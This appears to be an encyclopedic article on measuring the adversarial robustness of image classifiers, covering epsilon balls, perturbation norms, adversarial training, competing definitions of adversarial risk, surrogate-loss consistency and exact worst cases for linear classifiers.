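# Measuring adversarial robustness by expected worst-case loss within an epsilon ball, and using it to compare classifiers

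## Adversarial examples and how perturbations are measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, with pixel changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to misidentify an object it had identified correctly. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such alterations. To measure it, researchers must decide what counts as poor performance and how much alteration to allow. They have worked out both mainly for image classifiers.

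### Classifiers, losses and test error

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Research in this field often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image, in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck.

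A neural network does not produce a class straight away. Its last layer produces one score per class (a logit), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. In the standard set-up, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, lay out, a function called softmax also converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{c} \exp(z_c)}$$

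Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the prediction is cat.

A loss function turns a prediction and the true label into a penalty. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, so its average is the error rate. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. For the example picture, it is about 0.41 if the true class is cat and 1.41 if it is dog. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it reaches 6.9 when the network gives the true class a probability of one in a thousand.

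A small change to an image can raise the cross-entropy without affecting the 0-1 loss. Suppose a change to the cat picture lowers the cat score from 2 to 1.1 and leaves the other scores the same. The prediction is still cat, so the 0-1 loss is still 0, but the cross-entropy roughly doubles to 0.81. Training algorithms use cross-entropy or a similar loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, while the 0-1 loss stays flat and then jumps.

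Developers want to know a classifier's expected loss, which is its average loss over the whole distribution of inputs it might receive. Nobody has that distribution, so developers estimate the expected loss by averaging over a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 5%, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Averaging over the training images would underestimate the expected loss, because training fitted the network to those images. The difference between the expected loss and the training loss is called the generalisation gap.

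The estimate is valid only if future inputs come from the same source as the test images, and inputs designed to cause errors do not.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers fooled simpler classifiers well before they fooled deep networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to work from 1988, and then to two groups that demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two other teams independently found an effective general method that uses the model's gradients to search for an alteration that fools it. One of those teams, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

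They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make the network predict a chosen wrong class. The search succeeded reliably, even against networks with excellent test accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, some of the altered images looked identical to the originals. An image that fooled one network often also fooled another with a different architecture or training set, which counts against the explanation that each network has a few accidental flaws of its own.

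*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave largely linearly, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. If a score is linear in the pixels, $w^\top x$, adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. When each pixel moves by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the contributions add up. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. On this account, deep networks have the same weakness because they consist largely of near-linear pieces.

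The argument also led to a fast attack, where an attack is an algorithm that searches for a harmful perturbation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, a network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple method as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. The results show that these networks are linear enough for one step to fool them, but not that linearity is the whole cause.

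NIST calls this kind of attack an evasion attack. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define it by the adversary's goal, which is to generate adversarial examples, and their glossary places the modified sample at deployment, after training. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released for comment a new draft focused on attacks against agentic systems. The draft, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still lists "evasion" as a keyword.

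### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To make "slightly altered" precise, we need a way to measure the size of the change. If a grey image has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and these are changed to 103, 150 and 196, the perturbation is the difference, (3, 0, −4). Researchers measure its size with one of four norms, and the table gives the value of each norm for this perturbation and two others of the same image.

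| Norm | Rule | (3, 0, −4) | (4, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 5 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Infinity norm | largest absolute change | 4 | 4 | 7 |

L1 and L2 are cases of a general formula, the p-norm of a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ entries:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{k=1}^{n} |\delta_k|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

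As $p$ grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the $L_p$ norm approaches the infinity norm. L0, the number of changed pixels, is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves this number the same.

The choice of norm matters because a perturbation can be small under one norm and large under another. In the table, (0, 0, 7) is the smallest perturbation by L0 but the largest by L2 and the infinity norm. An L0 limit suits an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, while an infinity-norm limit suits one who can change every pixel, but only slightly.

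The epsilon ball is the set of permitted inputs, which are all those within distance $\epsilon$ of the original under the chosen norm. Under the infinity norm, this set is a cube. For the three-pixel image and an $\epsilon$ of 4, the first pixel can independently take any value from 96 to 104, the second from 146 to 154 and the third from 196 to 204. If values are whole numbers, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible images, few enough to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image with an $\epsilon$ of 8 has up to 17 possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, or about $10^{3780}$ images, so finding the worst one requires a better method than checking them all.

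Digital images commonly store each pixel value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels from 0 to 255. Most software divides these values by 255 before the image enters the network, so they run from 0 to 1 and one level equals 1/255. A perturbation size of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by at most eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because attacks on images normally must also stay within the valid range.

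Papers do not all report $\epsilon$ on the same pixel scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses $\epsilon = 8$ for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255 (8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), and $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST limit is equivalent to about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it is more than nine times as large as the CIFAR-10 limit, although the printed number is smaller.

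Goodfellow and colleagues argued that no sensible classifier should change its answer over differences smaller than one level of 8-bit storage, because the storage discards them. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that if $\epsilon$ is more than half the pixel range, an adversary can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Fairly large values of $\epsilon$ below that limit are workable on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits when those pixels are shifted well towards grey. The usual limits for photographs are much smaller and rest on a rough judgement about what people fail to notice.

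### Why random noise is the wrong test

Adding random noise of the permitted size to test images usually has little effect on a classifier's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, using networks whose ordinary test error was about 2%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error only to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Adversarial perturbations of about the same size, measured by root-mean-square change per pixel, raised it to 100%. The error is 100% by construction, since the search looked for images that fool the network, but the comparison shows that such images exist at a size where random noise has almost no effect.

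The linear score from before shows where the gap comes from. Suppose all $n$ weights have magnitude $m$, and noise moves each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, independently and with equal probability. The contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the total change has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. An attacker who chooses every sign can change the score by $\epsilon m n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times that standard deviation. This factor is 28 for an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

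Real networks are not linear, but similar theoretical results hold for a wider class of models. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations diverge in high dimensions for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is not too sharply curved. The extension covers intermediate cases in which the attacker can choose the worst direction only within a random subspace. As that subspace grows, the bounds move from the random-noise case to the worst case.

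A noise test estimates how often a random point near the image causes an error. This is a reasonable way to measure robustness to a grainy camera sensor, but an attacker can search for errors deliberately and needs to find only one. If one point in a billion inside the ball causes a misclassification, a test with a thousand random draws per image will almost certainly find no errors, while a search that follows the gradient may find one in a few steps.

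Adversarial risk measures how much loss an attacker can cause. For each input, it takes the largest loss from any perturbation within the limit, rather than the loss from a randomly drawn one, and averages these largest losses over the data.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial risk both as the quantity to minimise in training and as a measure for evaluating finished networks. They traced the idea of minimising a worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The method, called adversarial training, alternates two steps. An attack first perturbs each image in the current training batch to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels. The attack has to run again on every batch because each adjustment changes which perturbations raise the loss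 most.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of this training, using their one-step attack and an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. On MNIST it cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error on adversarial examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Noise is nearly as useless for training as it is for testing because most random perturbations are easy to classify correctly.

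Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% when a 20-step attack perturbed each image by up to 8/255. The 45.8% measures accuracy against one particular attack, so a more thorough search of the same epsilon ball could lower it but not raise it. Small networks did worse, and some predicted the same class for every image. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still counted adversarial training among the most promising defences, while noting that it reduces accuracy.

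## The definition and its variants

For a classifier $f$ and a perturbation size $\epsilon$, adversarial risk under the infinity norm is

$$R(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label, $\delta$ a perturbation, $f(x+\delta)$ the classifier's list of scores for the perturbed input, and $\ell$ the loss. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) state the formula for a general loss and a ball in any norm, and credit it to Mądry and colleagues.

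### The parts of the formula

The loss compares the scores for the perturbed input with the label of the original input. If the original picture shows a cat, "cat" is the only right answer for every input in the ball.

The maximum over the epsilon ball is inside the expectation, so the attacker knows the classifier, sees each input with its label, and picks a separate perturbation for every input. If the maximum were outside, the attacker would have to use the same perturbation for the whole dataset. Suppose there are two inputs and two possible perturbations. One perturbation causes losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on the two inputs, and the other causes 1.0 and 0.2. An attacker who chooses separately for each input causes an average loss of 1.0, while one who must use the same perturbation on both causes 0.6.

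The expectation averages these largest losses over the data distribution. As with ordinary test error, researchers estimate it from $n$ labelled test examples. In 2019, Tu, Zhang and Tao, in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, called the resulting average the adversarial empirical risk:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

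Under the 0-1 loss, a test image's worst-case loss is 1 if its epsilon ball contains any misclassified point, and 0 otherwise. The average over the test set is the robust error, and one minus the robust error is the robust accuracy.

When $\epsilon$ is zero, the input cannot be changed, so adversarial risk equals ordinary expected loss and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so the largest loss for each input cannot fall as $\epsilon$ grows. Adversarial risk is the average of these losses, so it cannot fall either.

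### Clean error plus boundary error

An input counts towards robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but makes a mistake somewhere else in the ball. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called the share of inputs in the latter group the boundary error, because these inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so

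$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Its clean error was therefore 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%, so most of its robust error came from images that it classified correctly without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES, around this split. It minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for errors on clean images and one for differences between the prediction on an image and the predictions on nearby images. They reported robust accuracy of about 57% in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%.

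Boundary error also has a geometric meaning. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write the robust error of a two-class classifier as its clean error plus $\epsilon$ times a kind of perimeter, which measures how much data lies close to the decision boundary. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this perimeter approaches the ordinary perimeter of the decision region, weighted by data density. For small $\epsilon$, robust error therefore rises fastest for classifiers with a long boundary through regions where data is dense.

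Reducing boundary error can increase clean error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has no clean error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error, and hence its robust error, is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% but no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%, lower than that of the classifier with no clean error.

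In this example, the stripes become thinner as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the conflict persists however small $\epsilon$ is. Morris and Murray instead kept the data distribution fixed and let $\epsilon$ shrink. They showed that, under certain conditions on the data, the classifier with the lowest robust error approaches the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. For two classes, Morris and colleagues later showed that the decision regions of these classifiers differ by a distance of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if it is smooth in a sense suited to the norm. The constant depends on the data and can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so with an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 the bound may be too large to be useful.

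### How the loss affects the ranking

With two classes, the margin $m$ of an input is the score of the true class minus the score of the other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+\exp(-m))$, called the logistic loss. This loss falls as the margin rises, so the most harmful perturbation is the one that minimizes the margin. The table shows the worst-case margins of two classifiers on the same two inputs, before and after multiplying all their scores by 10.

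| Classifier | Worst-case margins | Robust error | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0% | 0.668 |
| B | 1 and −0.2 | 50% | 0.556 |
| A, scores × 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 0.474 |
| B, scores × 10 | 10 and −2 | 50% | 1.063 |

Classifier A is correct throughout the balls around both inputs, but only by a small margin. An attacker can fool B on one of the inputs. B still has the lower adversarial risk under the logistic loss, because it fails only narrowly on that input and has a large margin on the other. Multiplying B's scores by 10 changes none of its predictions, but it nearly doubles B's loss, which then exceeds A's.

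The same problem affects almost every other loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, asked which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as robust error, whatever the dataset, the pair of classifiers and the value of $\epsilon$. They proved that the only such losses have the form

$$\ell(f(x),y)=b_y+a\cdot\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x),y),\qquad a>0$$

where $b_y$ is a constant that may differ between labels. A loss of this form takes the same value for every correct prediction with a given label. The logistic loss does not, since it keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident. The theorem holds for a general kind of attacker, and the usual one, with a fixed limit on every input, is a special case.

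Le and colleagues also proved that, at any positive $\epsilon$, a classifier with robust error close to 100% can have a lower adversarial cross-entropy than one with no robust error. For example, suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.01 on each of 100 inputs. Its robust error is zero, and its mean logistic loss is 0.6882. Another has a margin of −0.001 on 99 inputs and 10 on the last. Its robust error is 99%, but its mean loss is only 0.6867. These margins are contrived, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained networks on CIFAR-10 whose ranking reversed when they changed the loss from classification error to cross-entropy. They estimated the worst cases for these networks with their own attack.

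With three or more classes, a classifier may be correct at the point in the ball with the highest cross-entropy and wrong elsewhere in the ball. Suppose that at one point the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point, the true class has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would return the correctly classified point and miss the error. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robey and others for this effect.

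Comparisons of classifiers therefore usually report robust accuracy. It depends only on the predicted classes, so rescaling the scores cannot improve it, and 60% means the same for every network. But it treats a narrow error and a confident one alike. Someone who relies on a network's probabilities, not just its predicted classes, may have good reason to report adversarial cross-entropy as well.

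### Training on a surrogate loss

Training needs a smooth loss, called a surrogate, in place of the 0-1 loss. Minimising the adversarial risk under a surrogate may or may not also minimise robust error.

A very low surrogate risk does guarantee a low robust error. If an attacker can fool a two-class classifier on some input, the worst-case margin there is zero or negative, so the logistic loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.693. It follows that

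$$\text{robust error}\le\frac{\text{adversarial logistic risk}}{\log 2}$$

A classifier with an adversarial logistic risk of 0.069 has a robust error of at most 10%. Classifier A in the table has a risk of 0.668, which gives a nearly useless bound of 96%, although its robust error is zero. The bound is no help when the classes overlap so much that no classifier can reach a low risk.

In such cases, theorists ask whether the surrogate is consistent, meaning that any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error. Without an attacker, a convex surrogate is consistent if it is differentiable with a negative slope at a margin of zero, as the logistic loss is. Meunier and others proved in 2022 that, with an attacker, no convex surrogate is consistent for every data distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted the 2022 counterexample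 in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023).

In the counterexample, positive and negative inputs are equally common and are both uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius $r$. The attacker's $\epsilon$ is $2r$, so the attacker can move any input anywhere in the ball. A classifier that gives every input a score of zero has the lowest possible logistic risk, 0.693, and, if zero counts as "negative", the lowest possible robust error, 50%. A second classifier gives a score of 0.01 at the exact centre and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves every negative input to the centre and every positive input away from it, so the robust error is 100%. Every worst-case margin is −0.01, so the logistic risk is only 0.698. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings this risk as close to the minimum as we like, while the robust error stays at 100%.

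Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a surrogate $\phi$ avoids this failure for all distributions exactly when

$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)<\phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. If it is below $\phi(0)$, some nonzero score has a lower average loss than a score of zero, so training does not favour scores near zero. A convex loss can never satisfy this condition. The ramp-shaped loss $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$ does, because a score of $\rho$ or $-\rho$ gives an average loss of 1/2, while a score of zero gives 1. A sigmoid loss shifted away from zero also satisfies it.

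Typical convex losses are still consistent for many particular distributions. For data with a probability density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that such a loss is consistent for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from differences that do not affect the risk. Suppose each class follows a bell curve of the same width, with means at 0 and 2. The best classifier is unique when $\epsilon$ is below 1, half the distance between the means. Above that, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, so "always positive" and "always negative" are equally good. If the two bell curves have the same mean but different widths, the best classifier is unique at every $\epsilon$. Frank also cites a distribution for which the best robust classifier is not unique at any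 positive $\epsilon$, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the failures "rather atypical" and bounds how quickly robust error approaches its minimum as surrogate risk approaches its own. These results support adversarial training with cross-entropy, but they cover only two-class problems and a search over all possible classifiers. They don't justify ranking two trained networks by their cross-entropy, because neither network is necessarily close to the minimum.

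### Which label counts as right

The formula compares the prediction on a perturbed input with the label of the original input, but other definitions compare it with something else. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what they compare the prediction with. The table applies its three main definitions to a simple problem in which the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the true label is positive above zero, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

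| Definition | An attack succeeds if the prediction at $x+\delta$ differs from | Risk of a perfect classifier | Risk of "always positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label ("corrupted instance") | the true label of $x$ | 10% | 50% |
| Changed prediction | the prediction at $x$ | 10% | 0% |
| Error region | the true label of $x+\delta$ | 0% | 55% |

The changed-prediction definition measures only stability. The classifier that always answers "positive" never changes its prediction, so its risk is zero even though it is wrong about half the inputs. A perfect classifier has no risk under the error-region definition because it makes no mistakes, but its risk is 10% under the fixed-label definition because a tenth of the inputs are close enough to zero for the attacker to push them across the true dividing line.

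If the true label never changes inside any ball, the fixed-label and error-region definitions agree. If the classifier also classifies every unperturbed input correctly, the changed-prediction definition gives the same result.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which a successful attack always produces a mistake. They showed how much the definitions can differ using classifiers trained on 100-bit strings, where a string is positive if every bit on a certain list is 1. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip. When the list has 20 or more bits, a random training set almost never contains a positive example, so a standard learning algorithm keeps its starting guess that all 100 bits must be 1. An attacker must flip about 50 bits to change this classifier's prediction to "positive", so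 its robustness is about 50 under both the fixed-label and changed-prediction definitions. Under the error-region definition, the attacker can also succeed by making the string truly positive while the prediction stays "negative". For a 20-bit list this takes about 10 flips, so robustness is a fifth as large.

The error-region definition can also be unstable. If the threshold of the perfect classifier in the table moved from 0 to 0.001, its ordinary error would be 0.05%, but its error-region risk would jump from zero to just over 10%, because every input within 0.1 of the error region would count.

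Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also objected to the fixed label. If a perturbation turns an image of one class into an image of another, they argued, a classifier that notices the change should not incur a penalty. Their alternative uses a reference classifier $g$, such as human vision, and only permits perturbations that leave the reference label unchanged:

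$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\ \ell_{0\text{-}1}\big(f(x+\delta),g(x)\big)-\ell_{0\text{-}1}\big(f(x),g(x)\big)\right]$$

The subtraction removes errors that the classifier makes without any attack, so the result corresponds to boundary error rather than to all robust error. In the stripes example, with the true labels as the reference, the classifier that reproduces the stripes now has no adversarial risk and no clean error, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict. Suggala and colleagues proved more generally that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, then any classifier that minimises clean error plus a multiple of this adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier.

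They also showed that the fixed-label definition leads to the same conclusion if some Bayes classifier assigns the same label throughout the ball around almost every input. Without such a classifier, putting enough weight on adversarial risk always lowers clean accuracy. To illustrate this, they generated 100,000 points in two squares, with a gap of 1 between each square and the best dividing line. Each label had a 70% chance of matching the usual label for its square, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Linear classifiers trained with an infinity-norm $\epsilon$ of up to 1 reached this 30% minimum, and with a larger $\epsilon$ the clean error could be higher.

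The objection is sound in principle, but the alternatives are hard to apply because both the error-region definition and a human reference require the true label of every perturbed image, and test sets label only the originals. Evaluators therefore use the fixed label, which is a good substitute only if people would give every image in the ball the same label.

### The attacker as a shift in the data

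Papers that use the fixed label still describe the attacker in different ways. The attacker may pick a point from each ball, follow a rule that maps each input to a new point, or replace the whole data distribution with a nearby one. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) examines when these descriptions give the same robust error in two-class problems.

To compare the three attackers, Pydi and Jog needed a distance between distributions. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, is the smallest distance $d$ for which we can rearrange one distribution into the other without moving any of its probability further than $d$. Pydi and Jog proved that all three attackers cause the same robust error for any decision region that is a Borel set, a class that includes every region likely to arise in practice. In a longer version, Pydi and Jog (2022) also considered general losses,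 more than two classes and attackers who choose perturbations at random. Their equivalence results do not extend to the changed-prediction and error-region definitions, which measure different quantities.

The set of points within $\epsilon$ of a Borel set may not be a Borel set, so the probability in the definition might not exist. Pydi and Jog fix this by slightly extending the theory of probability. Morris and Murray avoid the problem by using an open ball, which leaves out the points at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$.

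The equivalence links adversarial risk to distributionally robust optimisation, a field that studies the worst expected loss over all distributions close to a given one. Writing $P$ for the data distribution, and letting the attacker move inputs but not change their labels,

$$R(f,\epsilon)=\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Adversarial risk is the highest ordinary risk a classifier could have if every input shifted by up to $\epsilon$. Frank (2024), in *A Theory of Adversarial Risks for Binary Classification*, proves the identity behind this for general functions, so it covers surrogate losses as well as the 0-1 loss.

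Much of distributionally robust optimisation uses other Wasserstein distances, which limit the average movement instead of the largest. With an average limit of 0.1, an attacker could leave 90% of inputs unchanged and move the other 10% by 1.0. Tu and colleagues proved that the worst-case risk under such a limit is at least as high as the adversarial risk with the same $\epsilon$. A guarantee against the average-limited attacker therefore also holds against the usual one, but the reverse is not true.

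Treating the attack as a shift in the data also gives the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve. For two equally common classes, it is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-D_\epsilon\big)$$

If each positive input is paired with a negative one so that as many pairs as possible are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, $D_\epsilon$ is the share of pairs that are further apart. When two inputs are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, their balls share a point, and any classifier must be wrong there about one of the two. In the stripes example, every positive input can pair with a negative one at a distance of $\epsilon$, so $D_\epsilon$ is zero and the lowest possible robust error is 50%. The classifier that always answers "positive" is therefore as robust as any classifier can be on that data. This formula comes from earlier work, and Pydi and Jog extended it to classes of unequal size. They also note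 that zero robust error is possible only if the two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart.

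## Linear classifiers, where the measure can be computed exactly

Finding the worst point in an epsilon ball is usually a hard search problem, but for a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra solve it and give the robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear two-class classifier computes the score $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight per input coordinate and $b$ is a constant. It predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes it to

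$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)+\sum_k y\,w_k\,\delta_k$$

Under the infinity norm, each $\delta_k$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore minimise the sum one coordinate at a time. The lowest possible value of $y\,w_k\,\delta_k$ is $-\epsilon|w_k|$, which the attacker reaches by moving the coordinate a full $\epsilon$ against the label. Adding up the coordinates gives

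$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and a positive input has a score of 1. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the attacker lowers the first and third coordinates by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. This lowers the score by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, so the prediction is still correct, but the logistic loss rises from 0.31 to 0.55. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the score falls by 1.05 and the prediction changes.

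The 0-1 loss and the logistic loss never fall when the margin falls, so the same perturbation is the worst one for both. For any such loss $\phi$, the adversarial risk is an ordinary average with a shifted margin:

$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss. Their one-step attack finds the exact worst case for this classifier. They trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. If pixels must stay within their valid range, the worst-case perturbation moves each one as far as the range allows, up to $\epsilon$. The worst case can still be computed exactly, but the margin may fall by less than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

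Minimising this risk is similar to L1 weight decay, a common training method that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the average loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that $\|w\|_1$ is inside the loss here, so it has almost no effect on inputs with a large margin, while weight decay penalises large weights whatever the margin.

With more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class and a separate margin over each other class. It is correct throughout the ball if its margin over every other class $j$ exceeds $\epsilon\|w_y-w_j\|_1$, so robust accuracy can still be computed exactly. Adversarial cross-entropy has no such simple formula, because it depends on all the other classes and the worst perturbation for one is usually not the worst for another.

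### Other norms and the minimum distance

For other norms, the answer comes from Hölder's inequality, which limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change a linear score:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Some perturbation always reaches this limit, so the worst-case margin falls by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. The L1 and infinity norms are duals of each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

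An attack succeeds once $\epsilon\|w\|_q$ is as large as the margin. The minimum distance for a correctly classified input is therefore

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

This formula is older than the research on adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gives an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm, which Mangasarian used to fit a plane that minimises the total distance of misclassified points from it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives formulas for the smallest successful perturbation in each norm. The table applies these formulas to the classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and an input with a score of 1.

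| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Minimum distance | Smallest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | L1: 3.5 | 0.29 | (−0.29, 0.29, −0.29) |
| L2 | L2: 2.29 | 0.44 | (−0.38, 0.19, −0.10) |
| L1 | Infinity norm: 2 | 0.50 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

Under the infinity norm, the attacker changes every coordinate equally. Under L2, the changes are proportional to the weights, and under L1, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight.

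Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and whose minimum distance is greater than $\epsilon$.

### One strong feature against a hundred weak ones

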